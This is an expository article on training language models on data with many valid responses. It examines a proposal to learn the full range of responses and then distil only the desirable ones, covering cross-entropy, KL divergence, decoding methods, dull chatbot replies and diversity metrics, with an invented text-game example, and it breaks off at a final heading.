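# Training language models on data with many valid responses, then selecting the desirable ones

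## Data with many valid responses, and the proposal to learn them all before choosing

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it mostly by having it predict enormous amounts of text that people have already written. In that text, one context often has many valid continuations. A forum question may draw a dozen different answers, and two players in the same room of a game may type different commands. Researchers call such data one-to-many. A developer usually wants the finished model to produce only some of those continuations. In *Learn What Is Possible, Then Choose What Is Best*, which first appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2022, Towle and Zhou (2023) proposed a two-step remedy in which one model learns the whole range of responses and a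 second model then learns from it to give only the desirable ones.

### Contexts, responses and probabilities

The context can be a question, a conversation so far or the state of a game. The response is whatever follows it. Models build responses out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary, in which "all" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The program picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response. So a model that only predicts the next token still defines a probability for every possible response x given the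 context c. These probabilities form the response distribution, written p(x|c).

The number of valid responses depends on the kind of text, and some contexts, such as "The square root of 4 is", allow only one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, argued that conversation is more one-to-many than translation, summarisation or paraphrase, because two speakers bring possibly competing goals to it. Outside conversation, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, give the example of the request "write a function that sorts a list", which has many correct answers. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives this multiplicity as the reason to have models output probabilities. A system limited to one fixed answer per context would have to choose arbitrarily among the correct ones, and training would penalise it for leaving out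 the others.

### Coal and an open furnace

Towle and Zhou worked with text-based games, in which the player reads a description of the surroundings and types commands such as "west" or "open door". In their example, the player has some coal and is near a furnace. The possible actions range from poor ("eat coal") to middling ("west") to the one that makes progress ("put coal in furnace").

The version below adds one more action and some percentages, all invented. Suppose many people have reached the point where they hold coal beside the open furnace, and a dataset records what each typed next.

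| Action | Share of players (invented) | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| west | 45% | no |
| examine furnace | 30% | no |
| eat coal | 15% | no |
| put coal in furnace | 10% | yes |

All four are valid, in the sense that the game understands them. Only the last is desirable, and it is the rarest.

Even with a model that reproduces these percentages perfectly, a developer still needs a rule for choosing an action, and the two basic rules both do badly. (Real models apply them token by token, but here each action counts as one unit.) Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so the player walks west every time. Sampling picks an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the player puts the coal in the furnace one time in ten and in their mouth more often than that.

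According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers of large models mostly use sampling, because greedy decoding produces generic and repetitive text. Developers usually adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 favours the common responses. At T = 0.5, "west" rises to about 62% and "put coal in furnace" drops to 3%. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, but however high it goes, the wanted action never exceeds 25%, and "eat coal" rises towards the same figure. Temperature adjusts each response's probability based only on how common the response is. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means typical, not correct, so information about which action is *wanted* has to come from somewhere else.

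### What next-token training rewards

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large, general dataset, mostly web text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller, curated dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers then commonly train it further on people's preferences between pairs of responses.

The first two stages share a measure of error, cross-entropy. At each position the model commits to its probabilities, the training text reveals the actual next token, and the loss is

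−log (probability the model gave to that token).

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. Fine-tuning works the same way, except that only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, and the prompt serves as a fixed beginning (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026, *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*). In both stages the target is "hard", meaning that it assigns probability 1 to the token that occurred and 0 to every other, including tokens that would have been good. When the dataset also has only one response for each context, the result is one-to-one training. Amin and colleagues say this is still the usual convention for fine-tuning in 2026, although several modern pipelines generate multiple candidate responses to each prompt.

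A model trained on single hard targets can still learn a distribution over responses, because its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In the furnace example, 45% of players go west and 10% put the coal in the furnace. With natural logarithms, a model that matches the true frequencies of all four actions incurs a loss of 0.80 whenever a player goes west and 2.30 whenever a player puts the coal in the furnace. Its average loss over all the players is 1.24. If the model instead assigns 85% to "west" and 5% to each of the other three actions, its loss on "west" falls to 0.16, but its loss on each of the others is 3.00, and the average rises to 1.72.

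Individual recorded responses can together show a model the range of valid ones only if the context recurs. In real text a long context seldom recurs word for word, so a model has to pool what it learns from similar contexts. Amin and colleagues argue that large collections full of near-duplicate prompts support this pooling well, because the several valid responses appear across different versions of the same request. A small dataset in which every prompt is different helps much less, and the single recorded response may be all the evidence a model gets about that kind of context.

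The same point has a standard mathematical form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it comes in two directions. With p for the data and q for the model:

- forward KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]
- reverse KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Forward KL averages over the responses in the data, while reverse KL averages over the responses the model produces. A model that always answers "west" has infinite forward KL because it gives zero probability to other actions that players took. Its reverse KL is only 0.80 because "west" is common in the data.

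Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL because, as Aboulalaâ shows, cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the data. At the furnace, that constant is the 1.24 above. The model that bet on "west" has a forward KL of 0.49, the difference between its cross-entropy of 1.72 and that constant.

The choice of direction matters most when the model isn't flexible enough to match the data. In that case, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), the forward KL typically favours covering every peak of the data, while the reverse KL often favours settling on one. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives an example with two linked variables, which are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. The approximating model has to set each variable independently, so it can't represent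 the link. Minimising the forward KL produces a model that covers both real combinations but also places 3/8 of its probability on mismatched pairs that never occur in the data. Minimising the reverse KL produces a model that puts all its probability on "both 1".

In the furnace example, ordinary training helps the developer by pushing the model to keep some probability on "put coal in furnace", even though that response is rare. But for the same reason, it also pushes the model to keep some probability on "eat coal", which the developer doesn't want.

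### The same problem on Reddit

Towle and Zhou had dialogue in mind, particularly models that learn conversation from Reddit, where users reply to posts and to one another in branching threads. To build the training data for DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues treated each path from an opening post to a final reply as a separate example, which gave them about 147 million dialogues from 2005 to 2017. A post with twenty branches therefore appears in at least twenty examples, each with its own continuation. For one test set, they selected 2,208 contexts with six or more human replies.

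Some replies to a post are thoughtful and some are hostile, and a model trained on them learns from both. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that models that imitate large collections of human conversation pick up toxic and biased language. Zhang and colleagues had removed replies containing phrases from a large blocklist and left out many forums likely to contain offensive content, but they still withheld the code for generating replies, citing occasional toxic output.

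How often a reply occurs is also a poor guide to how most people would respond. *Just Say No* (2021) reports that Reddit users agreed with the preceding comment 41.62% of the time when it was offensive and only 12.89% of the time when it was safe. The paper's hypothesis is that people who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to reply. Dialogue models trained on public Reddit threads learn the same pattern, and a model that matched its training data perfectly would still reproduce it.

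Developers do delete bad replies before training, but Xu and colleagues point out that a model trained without offensive language can be more vulnerable to it when a user brings it up, partly because their models often copied what was said to them. Training only on desirable responses is also difficult because there are usually too few of them. Towle and Zhou's purely desirable data were 28 walkthroughs, complete lists of the moves that win a game, compared with roughly 210,000 recorded moves by ordinary players. They judged the walkthroughs too limited to generalise from easily, and propose using both datasets, the large one for its range of responses and the small one as the standard for which responses are desirable.

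### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the case for learning everything first goes like this:

1. Training data hold many responses to the same context, and some of those responses are undesirable.
2. One-to-one training on such data teaches a model only the average response, and the rest of the range is lost.
3. A latent variable can hold the whole range. This is an unobserved quantity, such as the speaker's intent, that helps to determine which response comes out; fix it at a different value and the model predicts a different response.
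4. Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), can pass on only the desirable part of what the teacher has learned.

At the furnace, one value of the latent variable might lead the teacher to choose "west" and another to choose "put coal in furnace". The student then trains on the winning moves, guided by the teacher's probabilities, and should end up choosing "put coal in furnace". Towle and Zhou call their version of this method PASA.

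One premise can be false even if the others are true, so the following sections examine each of them. The first is already well supported, at least for dialogue and games.

The second claim is much less secure. Towle and Zhou take it from work on early neural chatbots, which tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) repeat Jiwei Li and colleagues' 2016 explanation that the training objective favours responses that are probable whatever the context. But "average" could mean several things here, and the arithmetic above rules out the simplest reading. A model that has matched the 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent still assigns probability to "put coal in furnace". Greedy decoding would not output it, but that is a fault in how the developer picks a response, and fixing it might take much less compute than a second model.

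This also affects the third premise. If an ordinary model can already represent the full range of responses in p(x|c), a latent variable needs another justification, perhaps that it makes the different kinds of response easier to separate and produce on demand.

The fourth premise is the most demanding, because the student is supposed to benefit from a teacher that has learned about eating coal, and from hostile replies in the Reddit case, without acquiring any tendency to produce either. A student that usually picks the best action would satisfy a developer who cares only about the score, but it might still have some tendency to take the other actions.

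## What "the average response" means and when training produces it

The second premise rests on one sentence, in which Towle and Zhou say that one-to-one training leads to models "only learning to predict the average response". Similar wording was common in chatbot research. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) attributes bland replies to a training objective that makes models "average out" the training data. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019), Csaky, Purgai and Recski say that when a message has several recorded replies, the model has to learn some sort of average of them. "Average" could mean at least four things here, and the premise is true for only some of them.

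### Four senses of the word

"Average" usually means the arithmetic mean. Suppose half the players leave a room by the west exit and half by the east, and a developer codes the exits as −1 and +1 and trains a model to predict the number with the smallest squared error. The best prediction is 0, which means standing still, something no player did. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it assigns a probability to each response instead of choosing a point between them. At the furnace, the hard target for a player who went west is the list (1, 0, 0, 0), with one place for each action. The mean of these lists over all players is (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10), which is the response distribution itself, so averaging hard targets preserves the range of responses.

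"The average response" could also mean the most common one, which at the furnace is "west". Towle and Zhou's illustration fits this sense. They compare their method with CALM, an earlier system that fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on the same recorded games, and report that CALM favored "west" because it was the more common output.

A third possibility is the generic reply. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, call a reply generic if it fits many contexts equally well. They propose comparing a reply's probability in its own context with its probability in other, randomly chosen contexts. "West" is generic because it works in any room with a west exit, while "examine furnace" needs a furnace. But the most common response isn't always generic. When a player with the key is at a locked door, the most common command may well be "unlock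 door".

Finally, "average" can mean a blend of many speakers. Suppose the 10% who put the coal in the furnace are experts, and they are also the only players to make the right move at each of the next two puzzles. In the data, 10% of players then make all three right moves. A model that is given only the current room and samples each move separately will make all three 0.1% of the time, because it switches between expert and novice play. A model that is also given the earlier moves can do much better, since a player who has just solved one puzzle is probably an expert. Galetzka and colleagues point out that dialogue data have the same problem when they mix many personalities without labelling them. Blending is a different fault from dullness, and *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, lists the two separately.

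### Why one response per context can be enough

Cross-entropy training doesn't aim at the most common response, the generic one or an incoherent blend. It aims at the true response distribution, and the proof is short. For a given context, with p for the data and q for the model as before, the average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the constant mentioned earlier, and the second is the forward KL divergence. To see that the divergence can't be negative, take the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1, and set t = q(x)/p(x):

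−KL = Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0.

The sums are over the responses that occur in the data, so the p(x) add up to 1 and the q(x) add up to at most 1. The divergence is therefore zero when q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise.

Suppose the dataset has only one response for each context, drawn at random from p(x|c). The loss on that example is −log q(x|c). Its expected value over x is Σ p(x|c) [−log q(x|c)], the same cross-entropy as before. Recording twenty responses per context would make the estimate less noisy, but the same q would minimize the expected loss.

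At the furnace, a model that assigns 25% to each of the four actions has an average loss of 1.39 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The average loss is 1.24 nats for a model that assigns the true percentages and infinite for one that assigns 100% to "west".

Taken literally, then, the second premise is false for a model that can represent the distribution, has enough data, and samples its responses. Real systems can fail to meet any of these conditions.

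A model lacks flexibility if, for instance, it can't distinguish two contexts. Suppose it can't distinguish the furnace room from an equally common corridor where everyone goes west. The best it can do is predict the mean of the two distributions, which gives "west" 72.5% and "put coal in furnace" 5%. In this case training does produce an average, and it halves the probability of the desirable action in the furnace room.

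The one-to-one format matters most when data is scarce. The proof concerns the expected loss, but developers minimise the loss on a finite dataset. If every context is unique and has one recorded response, a flexible enough model can memorise them all, giving each a probability of 1. Its training loss is then zero, well below 1.24, but it has learned nothing about the range of valid responses. With ten recorded players per room, the same model could minimise its training loss only by reproducing the frequencies among those ten. This shortage occurs in real dialogue data. According to Csaky and colleagues, 60,000 of the 72,000 distinct messages in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, appear with only one reply.

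The remaining condition is sampling, which neither greedy decoding nor beam search does. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses to approximate the most probable complete one. Both methods are meant to find the most common response, whatever else the model has learned, and nearly all early chatbot research used one or the other.

### Where "I don't know" came from

In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015), Serban, Sordoni and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, a predecessor of today's language models, on about 196,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts. When they used beam search to find the most probable third turn, most of the results were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". They suggested three possible reasons: the data were too scarce for the models to learn more than the most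 frequent utterances, punctuation and pronouns dominated the training signal, and two turns were too little context.

When Serban and colleagues sampled from the models instead, the problem did not occur. The samples contained many topic-specific words and often stayed on topic. This counts heavily against the second premise, because the training was the same and only the decoding differed. However, this is only an observation, as they didn't report how often either method gave a generic reply.

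Towle and Zhou cite *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) for the premise. Li and colleagues trained one model on film subtitles, where 0.45% of the sentences contained "I don't know". When the model generated replies with beam search, that phrase and three other stock phrases made up 32% of its output.

One reason is that specific answers split the probability among themselves. Suppose 95% of people give their name when asked for it, spread evenly over 1,000 names, and 1% reply "I don't know". Each name has a probability of 0.095%, so "I don't know" is about ten times as probable as any single name, even though nearly everyone answers the question. Li and colleagues' model behaved much like this. For "what is your name", "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert",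 but the names appeared further down the list of candidates.

Their remedy was to choose the reply that maximises

log p(x|c) − λ log p(x),

where p(x) is the reply's probability regardless of context and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 1 this is the (pointwise) mutual information between context and reply, which measures how much more probable the context makes the reply. Maximising it directly tended to give ungrammatical sentences, because fluent text also has a high p(x), so Li and colleagues penalised only the first few words. They also tried an equivalent form,

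(1 − λ) log p(x|c) + λ log p(c|x),

which rewards replies from which a second model can predict the original message. For this version they generated a long list of candidates with beam search, 200 wide, and reordered it.

On Twitter data, reordering raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. It also raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. Human judges preferred the reordered replies to the originals by a modest margin, though they had been told to favour the more specific reply.

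Li and colleagues blamed the objective, but they trained their models in the ordinary way and applied the new formula only when choosing a reply. In the reordered version, every improved reply was already on the list that the ordinary model had produced. This supports the claim that the *most probable* reply is dull, and is evidence against the claim that the model has lost the others. In a footnote, they reject sampling on principle because they prefer optimising a better objective exactly to adding noise to an inadequate one. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (Baheti, Ritter and colleagues, 2018) attributes the dullness more precisely to the use of conditional likelihood as a *decoding* objective.

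A reply that isn't dull can still be undesirable. To apply the formula to the furnace example, suppose this situation accounts for one in every thousand recorded moves, and players type "eat coal" and "put coal in furnace" only there. Suppose also that "west" makes up 5% of all moves and "examine furnace" 0.05%.

| Action | p(x given c) | p(x) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
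| west | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| examine furnace | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 6.40 | 5.64 |
| eat coal | 0.15 | 0.00015 | 6.91 | 6.03 |
| put coal in furnace | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 6.91 | 5.99 |

The formula rules out "west". But at λ = 1 it can't distinguish between the two coal actions, since both are unique to this situation, and at any smaller λ it ranks eating the coal higher because more players chose it.

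### Shuffled translations

Neural translation systems of the time used the same kind of model as chatbots but didn't produce such dull output. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that the data caused the difference, because a message has many plausible replies but a sentence has few translations. To test this, they took 5.8 million pairs of English sentences and German translations, and shuffled the German sentences in some or all of the pairs. They kept the model and its settings the same and compared the length and vocabulary of the output. Word entropy in the table measures how widely the generated words spread over the vocabulary.

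| Share of pairs shuffled | Length, as % of human translations | Word entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% | 97.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% | 96.6 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% | 92.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| 100% | 74.0 | 4.46 | 0.024 |

The output does get shorter and more repetitive, as it does in dialogue. There, the same kind of model wrote replies 81.3% as long as the human ones. Wei and colleagues cautiously conclude that having many plausible replies could be one cause of the problem.

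It's doubtful, however, that shuffling imitates having many valid replies, because a shuffled German sentence is unrelated to the English one. After a complete shuffle, the source carries no information about the target, so p(x|c) is the same as p(x) for every source, and the best possible model ignores its input. In conversation, "What are you going to do?" has many valid replies, but most sentences still aren't among them.

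The table supports the same conclusion. Shuffling three-quarters of the pairs lowered word entropy by only 0.59, while shuffling the last quarter lowered it by another 4.93. This makes sense if the link to the source is what matters. At 75%, an English sentence still has about a one-in-four chance of appearing with its proper translation, while the wrong translations are spread over millions of sentences. The proper translation therefore remains by far the most probable, and a search for the most probable output can still find it until all the pairs are shuffled.

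Decoding also matters here. Wei and colleagues searched for the most probable output, which after a complete shuffle is much the same for every source sentence. A perfectly trained model that *sampled* would have written German sentences of normal length and vocabulary, but unrelated to the English. A better test of their idea would give each English sentence several different correct translations, so that the German still depends on the English.

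### Removing the open-ended messages

If messages with many replies are what makes a model dull, taking them out of the training data should help. Csaky and colleagues tried this. For each message s in DailyDialog they computed the entropy of the replies t that followed it,

H(s) = −Σ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s),

with probabilities taken from the counts in the data. "What did you do today?" scores high, and "What color is the sky?" scores low. They computed the same quantity in reverse for each reply, based on the messages that came before it, so that a reply like "I don't know", which follows all sorts of messages, also scores high. Then they deleted every pair in which the message, the reply or either one scored above 1 bit, and trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on what was left.

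The table gives results on the unfiltered test set, from the point in training with the lowest loss on held-out conversations. It shows distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs generated.

| Training data | Pairs removed | Reply length (words) | Word entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 8.6 | 7.30 | 0.149 |
| Without open-ended messages | 5.64% | 9.4 | 7.19 | 0.130 |
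| Without generic replies | 6.98% | 10.9 | 7.67 | 0.150 |

Removing the one-to-many messages made the replies slightly longer but less varied than those of the unfiltered model. Removing the generic replies worked better. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that contexts with many valid responses cause the averaging. They suggest that the cause is particular replies that follow almost any message.

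The evidence is limited. Csaky and colleagues used 17 automatic measures and no human judges, and on their Twitter data, randomly chosen replies scored better than the model's on some of these measures. The differences between the filters also shrank with longer training. Csaky and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so the experiment can't show the range of replies the models had learned.

Neither filter is much use to a developer who wants one rare response. The actions at the furnace have an entropy of 1.78 bits, so the first filter would delete the whole situation, including the winning move. The second would delete "west" and leave "examine furnace" at 55%, "eat coal" at 27% and "put coal in furnace" at 18%.

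In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) proposed that dull chatbots are over-confident, which they describe as a frequent symptom of overfitting. They plotted the token probabilities for one input and found that the highest probability kept growing as the reply went on. If this happened generally, the learned distribution itself would have narrowed, and sampling from it wouldn't fully fix the dullness. But when Csaky and colleagues trained their unfiltered model far past the point of overfitting, its replies grew from 8.6 to 11.5 words and the share of distinct word pairs doubled to 0.297. DailyDialog's training and test sets share many identical messages, so some of this text may be memorised. Even so, overfitting made this model's replies more specific, and occasionally too specific to be relevant.

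### Whether current base models sample faithfully

Those systems were small by today's standards. The proof implies that a large model trained on a lot of text should come close to the true distribution, at least while it is still a base model, meaning one that hasn't been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning tends to narrow the model's distribution.

One way to check is to ask a model for samples from a known distribution. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models came much closer to an even spread than the fine-tuned ones, but they already answered "7" most often, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one.

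*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested how well three base models and their fine-tuned versions sample from five target distributions, including a fair coin and some uneven five-way choices. The measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. It is 0 for a perfect match, and a player who always goes west would score 0.55 against the furnace data. The base models averaged 0.19 to 0.20, though all three did badly on the uneven five-way choices. The fine-tuned versions averaged 0.34 to 0.54.

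These tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction about probabilities, which is a different skill from matching its training text. People also pick 7 too often when asked for a random number, so a base model that does the same may be reproducing its data faithfully.

Comparing models with people's actual continuations is more direct. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, did this for GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT, using texts that many people had each continued with one word. The models' predictions showed fairly low agreement with the spread of human answers. But the volunteers in such a study aren't the people who wrote the training text, and the samples are small. Even the largest datasets of this kind have only 40 to 100 answers per context, according to *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024). A word that one person in a hundred would choose has a two-in-three chance of being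 missing from 40 answers.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) more directly supports the claim that single sampled responses can teach a distribution. It reports on 12 models fine-tuned on synthetic prompts to draw samples from mathematical distributions. Training with soft targets and training with hard targets both substantially improved the models' sampling, including on families of distributions absent from the training data.

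Models have more trouble matching the true distribution when responses are longer. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generated, meaning its average loss on its own samples. The two are equal if the model matches the true distribution, but they can also be equal when it doesn't. For example, a model that gives every action at the furnace 25% scores 1.39 on both. In the experiments, the entropy was well above the loss, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer.

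The cause they describe is accumulated error. In training, the model predicts each token from human text, but in use it continues from its own output, including its small mistakes. If the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, the entropy at step t can be off by as much as ε + √(εt). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.11 nats at the first step and about 3.2 at the thousandth. Larger models barely reduced the error on ordinary text, though it fell faster on code. At the rate Cao and colleagues measured for ordinary text, cutting the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

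This error is the opposite of the one in the second premise. A base model that writes at length produces too wide a range, with too many improbable tokens, and developers usually respond by excluding the least probable ones. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to a chosen share and discards the rest. With a share of 90%, top-p sampling at the furnace keeps "west", "examine furnace" and "eat coal" and discards the winning move.

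## What it means for a model to have the full range of responses

The second premise is that ordinary training loses most of the range of responses, and the third is that a latent variable can hold all of it. Testing either premise requires a way to tell whether a model has the full range. "Having the full range" can refer to several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

### Four properties

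*Coverage* is the share of valid kinds of response that a model can produce. *Calibration* means each response appears as often as it should, which in the furnace example is as often as players typed it. *Diversity* means the outputs differ from one another, whether or not anyone would want them. *Quality* is how good each output is on its own, and here it is the share of outputs that are "put coal in furnace".

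The table compares five invented models of the furnace room. Distance from the players is the total variation distance used in the previous section, where 1 means no overlap.

| Model | Valid actions covered | Distance from the players | Chance that two outputs differ | Wanted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "put coal in furnace" | 1 of 4 | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |
| "west" 97%, the other actions 1% each | 4 of 4 | 0.52 | 6% | 1% |
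| A new meaningless command every time | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| The players' percentages, rescaled to leave out the winning move | 3 of 4 | 0.10 | 61% | 0% |
| The players' exact percentages | 4 of 4 | 0 | 68% | 10% |

The model that always wins has only quality, the model that goes west 97% of the time has only coverage, and the model that types nonsense has only diversity. Calibration is harder to isolate, because a perfectly calibrated model also covers everything and matches the players' diversity. But a nearly calibrated model, at a distance of 0.10, can still never take the one action that the developer wants.

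Towle and Zhou's proposal depends most on coverage in the first step and on quality in the second. A teacher that gets the percentages somewhat wrong may still be useful, but it can't pass on a winning move that it no longer produces.

### How many samples a model gets

Strictly speaking, nearly every language model has full coverage, because it gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero. Saying that a model "can produce" a response is therefore only meaningful with a limit on the number of samples. If the winning move in a game has a probability of 10%, ten samples will include it 65% of the time, but if its probability is 1%, they will include it only about 10% of the time.

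In programming, where automatic tests can decide whether an answer is correct, the usual measure of this kind is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a way to estimate it. Generate n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k of the n samples, chosen at random, are all wrong.

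A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, takes c/n as the success rate and is too low on average. If a winning move has a probability of 10% and n and k are both 10, this estimate averages 49%, while the true figure is 65%. The better formula is right on average as long as the samples are independent draws for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

With k = 1, the measure tracks quality. As k grows, it increasingly tracks whether the model can produce any correct response. It doesn't count how many different ones the model can produce, so a model that can sort a list in only one way can score as well as a model that can do it in ten.

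### Precision and recall

To measure how much of the range a model covers, one can compare its outputs with a list of known good responses, called references. Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, did this for telephone conversations. For a context c with M references r and N generated responses h, they defined

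- precision(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ d(rⱼ, hᵢ)
- recall(c) = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ d(rⱼ, hᵢ)

Here d is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Precision is the average score between each generated response and its closest reference, so it reflects quality. Recall is the average score between each reference and its closest generated response, so it reflects coverage. Zhao and colleagues computed d in several ways, including word overlap and whether the two responses share the same dialogue act, such as making a statement or answering yes.

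In the furnace example, the four actions are the references, and d is 1 when two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. A model that always goes west has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model also has a precision of 1, but its recall averages 0.86 with ten samples.

Neither number measures calibration. Given enough samples, the model that goes west 97% of the time would also reach a recall of 1. Precision also measures only the kind of quality that the references have, and players typed "eat coal", so it gets a perfect score here.

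### Why one reference isn't enough

A recorded conversation normally supplies only one reply to each context. Suppose a test set has 100 rooms, each with one recorded command. A model that always gives the same command in a given room matches the record in 45 of them. In the other 55, the model may be wrong, or it may have given a valid command that the recorded player didn't choose. Each room may have one valid command or twenty. The test set would look the same in all these cases, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the valid responses the model covers.

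Such a test can also reward a narrow model. At the furnace, a model that always goes west matches a randomly chosen player 45% of the time, while a perfectly calibrated model matches only 32.5%, because both its choices and the players' choices vary.

The loss on held-out text, meaning real text that the model didn't train on, is one useful measure that does work with a single reference. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a set of tools for comparing text generators, calls it NLL-test. As the previous section proved, a perfectly calibrated model has the lowest expected loss, so NLL-test tracks calibration. It penalises a gap in coverage only in proportion to how often people gave the missing response.

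That weighting may not suit the developer. At the furnace, a model that cuts the winning move's probability to 3%, and scales up the other actions to compensate, has an average loss of 1.29. A model that gives all four actions 25% has a higher loss, 1.39, even though it makes the winning move about eight times as often.

The alternative is to collect more references. For each test context, Zhao and colleagues retrieved ten candidate replies from similar points in other conversations on the same topic. For a sample of 240 contexts, two experts judged which candidates were appropriate, and a classifier trained on their judgements filtered the rest. This gave an average of 6.69 extra references per context, covering 4.2 dialogue acts. But the classifier agreed with the experts only 71% of the time, so the references probably include some bad replies and omit some good ones.

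### Counting words

Measures of diversity don't require reference responses, which makes them easy to compute but also easy to misread. The best known in dialogue research is Distinct-n, which was used for the word-pair figures in the previous section. Li and colleagues calculated it by dividing the number of different words (n = 1) or word pairs (n = 2) in a model's output by the total number of words.

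Distinct-1 depends on how much text the model generates. The four furnace commands contain nine words, seven of them different, so their Distinct-1 is 7/9, or 0.78. A model that generates each of the same four commands a hundred times scores 0.008, although its range of actions is the same.

Researchers also usually compute Distinct-n over the replies to all the test contexts together. A model with one fixed reply per context can then score well, as long as the replies differ between contexts. The score is a weak indicator of quality. In Li and colleagues' Twitter experiment, an older statistical translation system scored 0.351 on Distinct-2 and their basic neural model scored 0.107, but the older system's replies overlapped less with human replies.

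Zhu and colleagues proposed Self-BLEU to detect mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few distinct outputs. Self-BLEU uses BLEU to score each generated sentence on its overlap with all the others, then averages the scores, so a high score means low diversity. Ordinary BLEU can't detect mode collapse because, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out, a model that only repeats one sentence from the reference text gets a perfect score.

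Zhu and colleagues' results show why both scores are needed. They used image captions to compare a model trained in the ordinary way with LeakGAN, which also learns from a second network that tries to tell LeakGAN's output from real text. The scores below count matching sequences of up to four words.

| Model | BLEU against unseen captions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.305 | 0.583 |
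| LeakGAN | 0.355 | 0.848 |

LeakGAN's captions were closer to real ones but much more like each other. On BLEU alone, it would simply look better.

Some researchers found that Self-BLEU could miss mode collapse, according to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020). The metric also compares only wording, so five paraphrases of "I don't know" can look diverse.

### Counting answers that differ to a user

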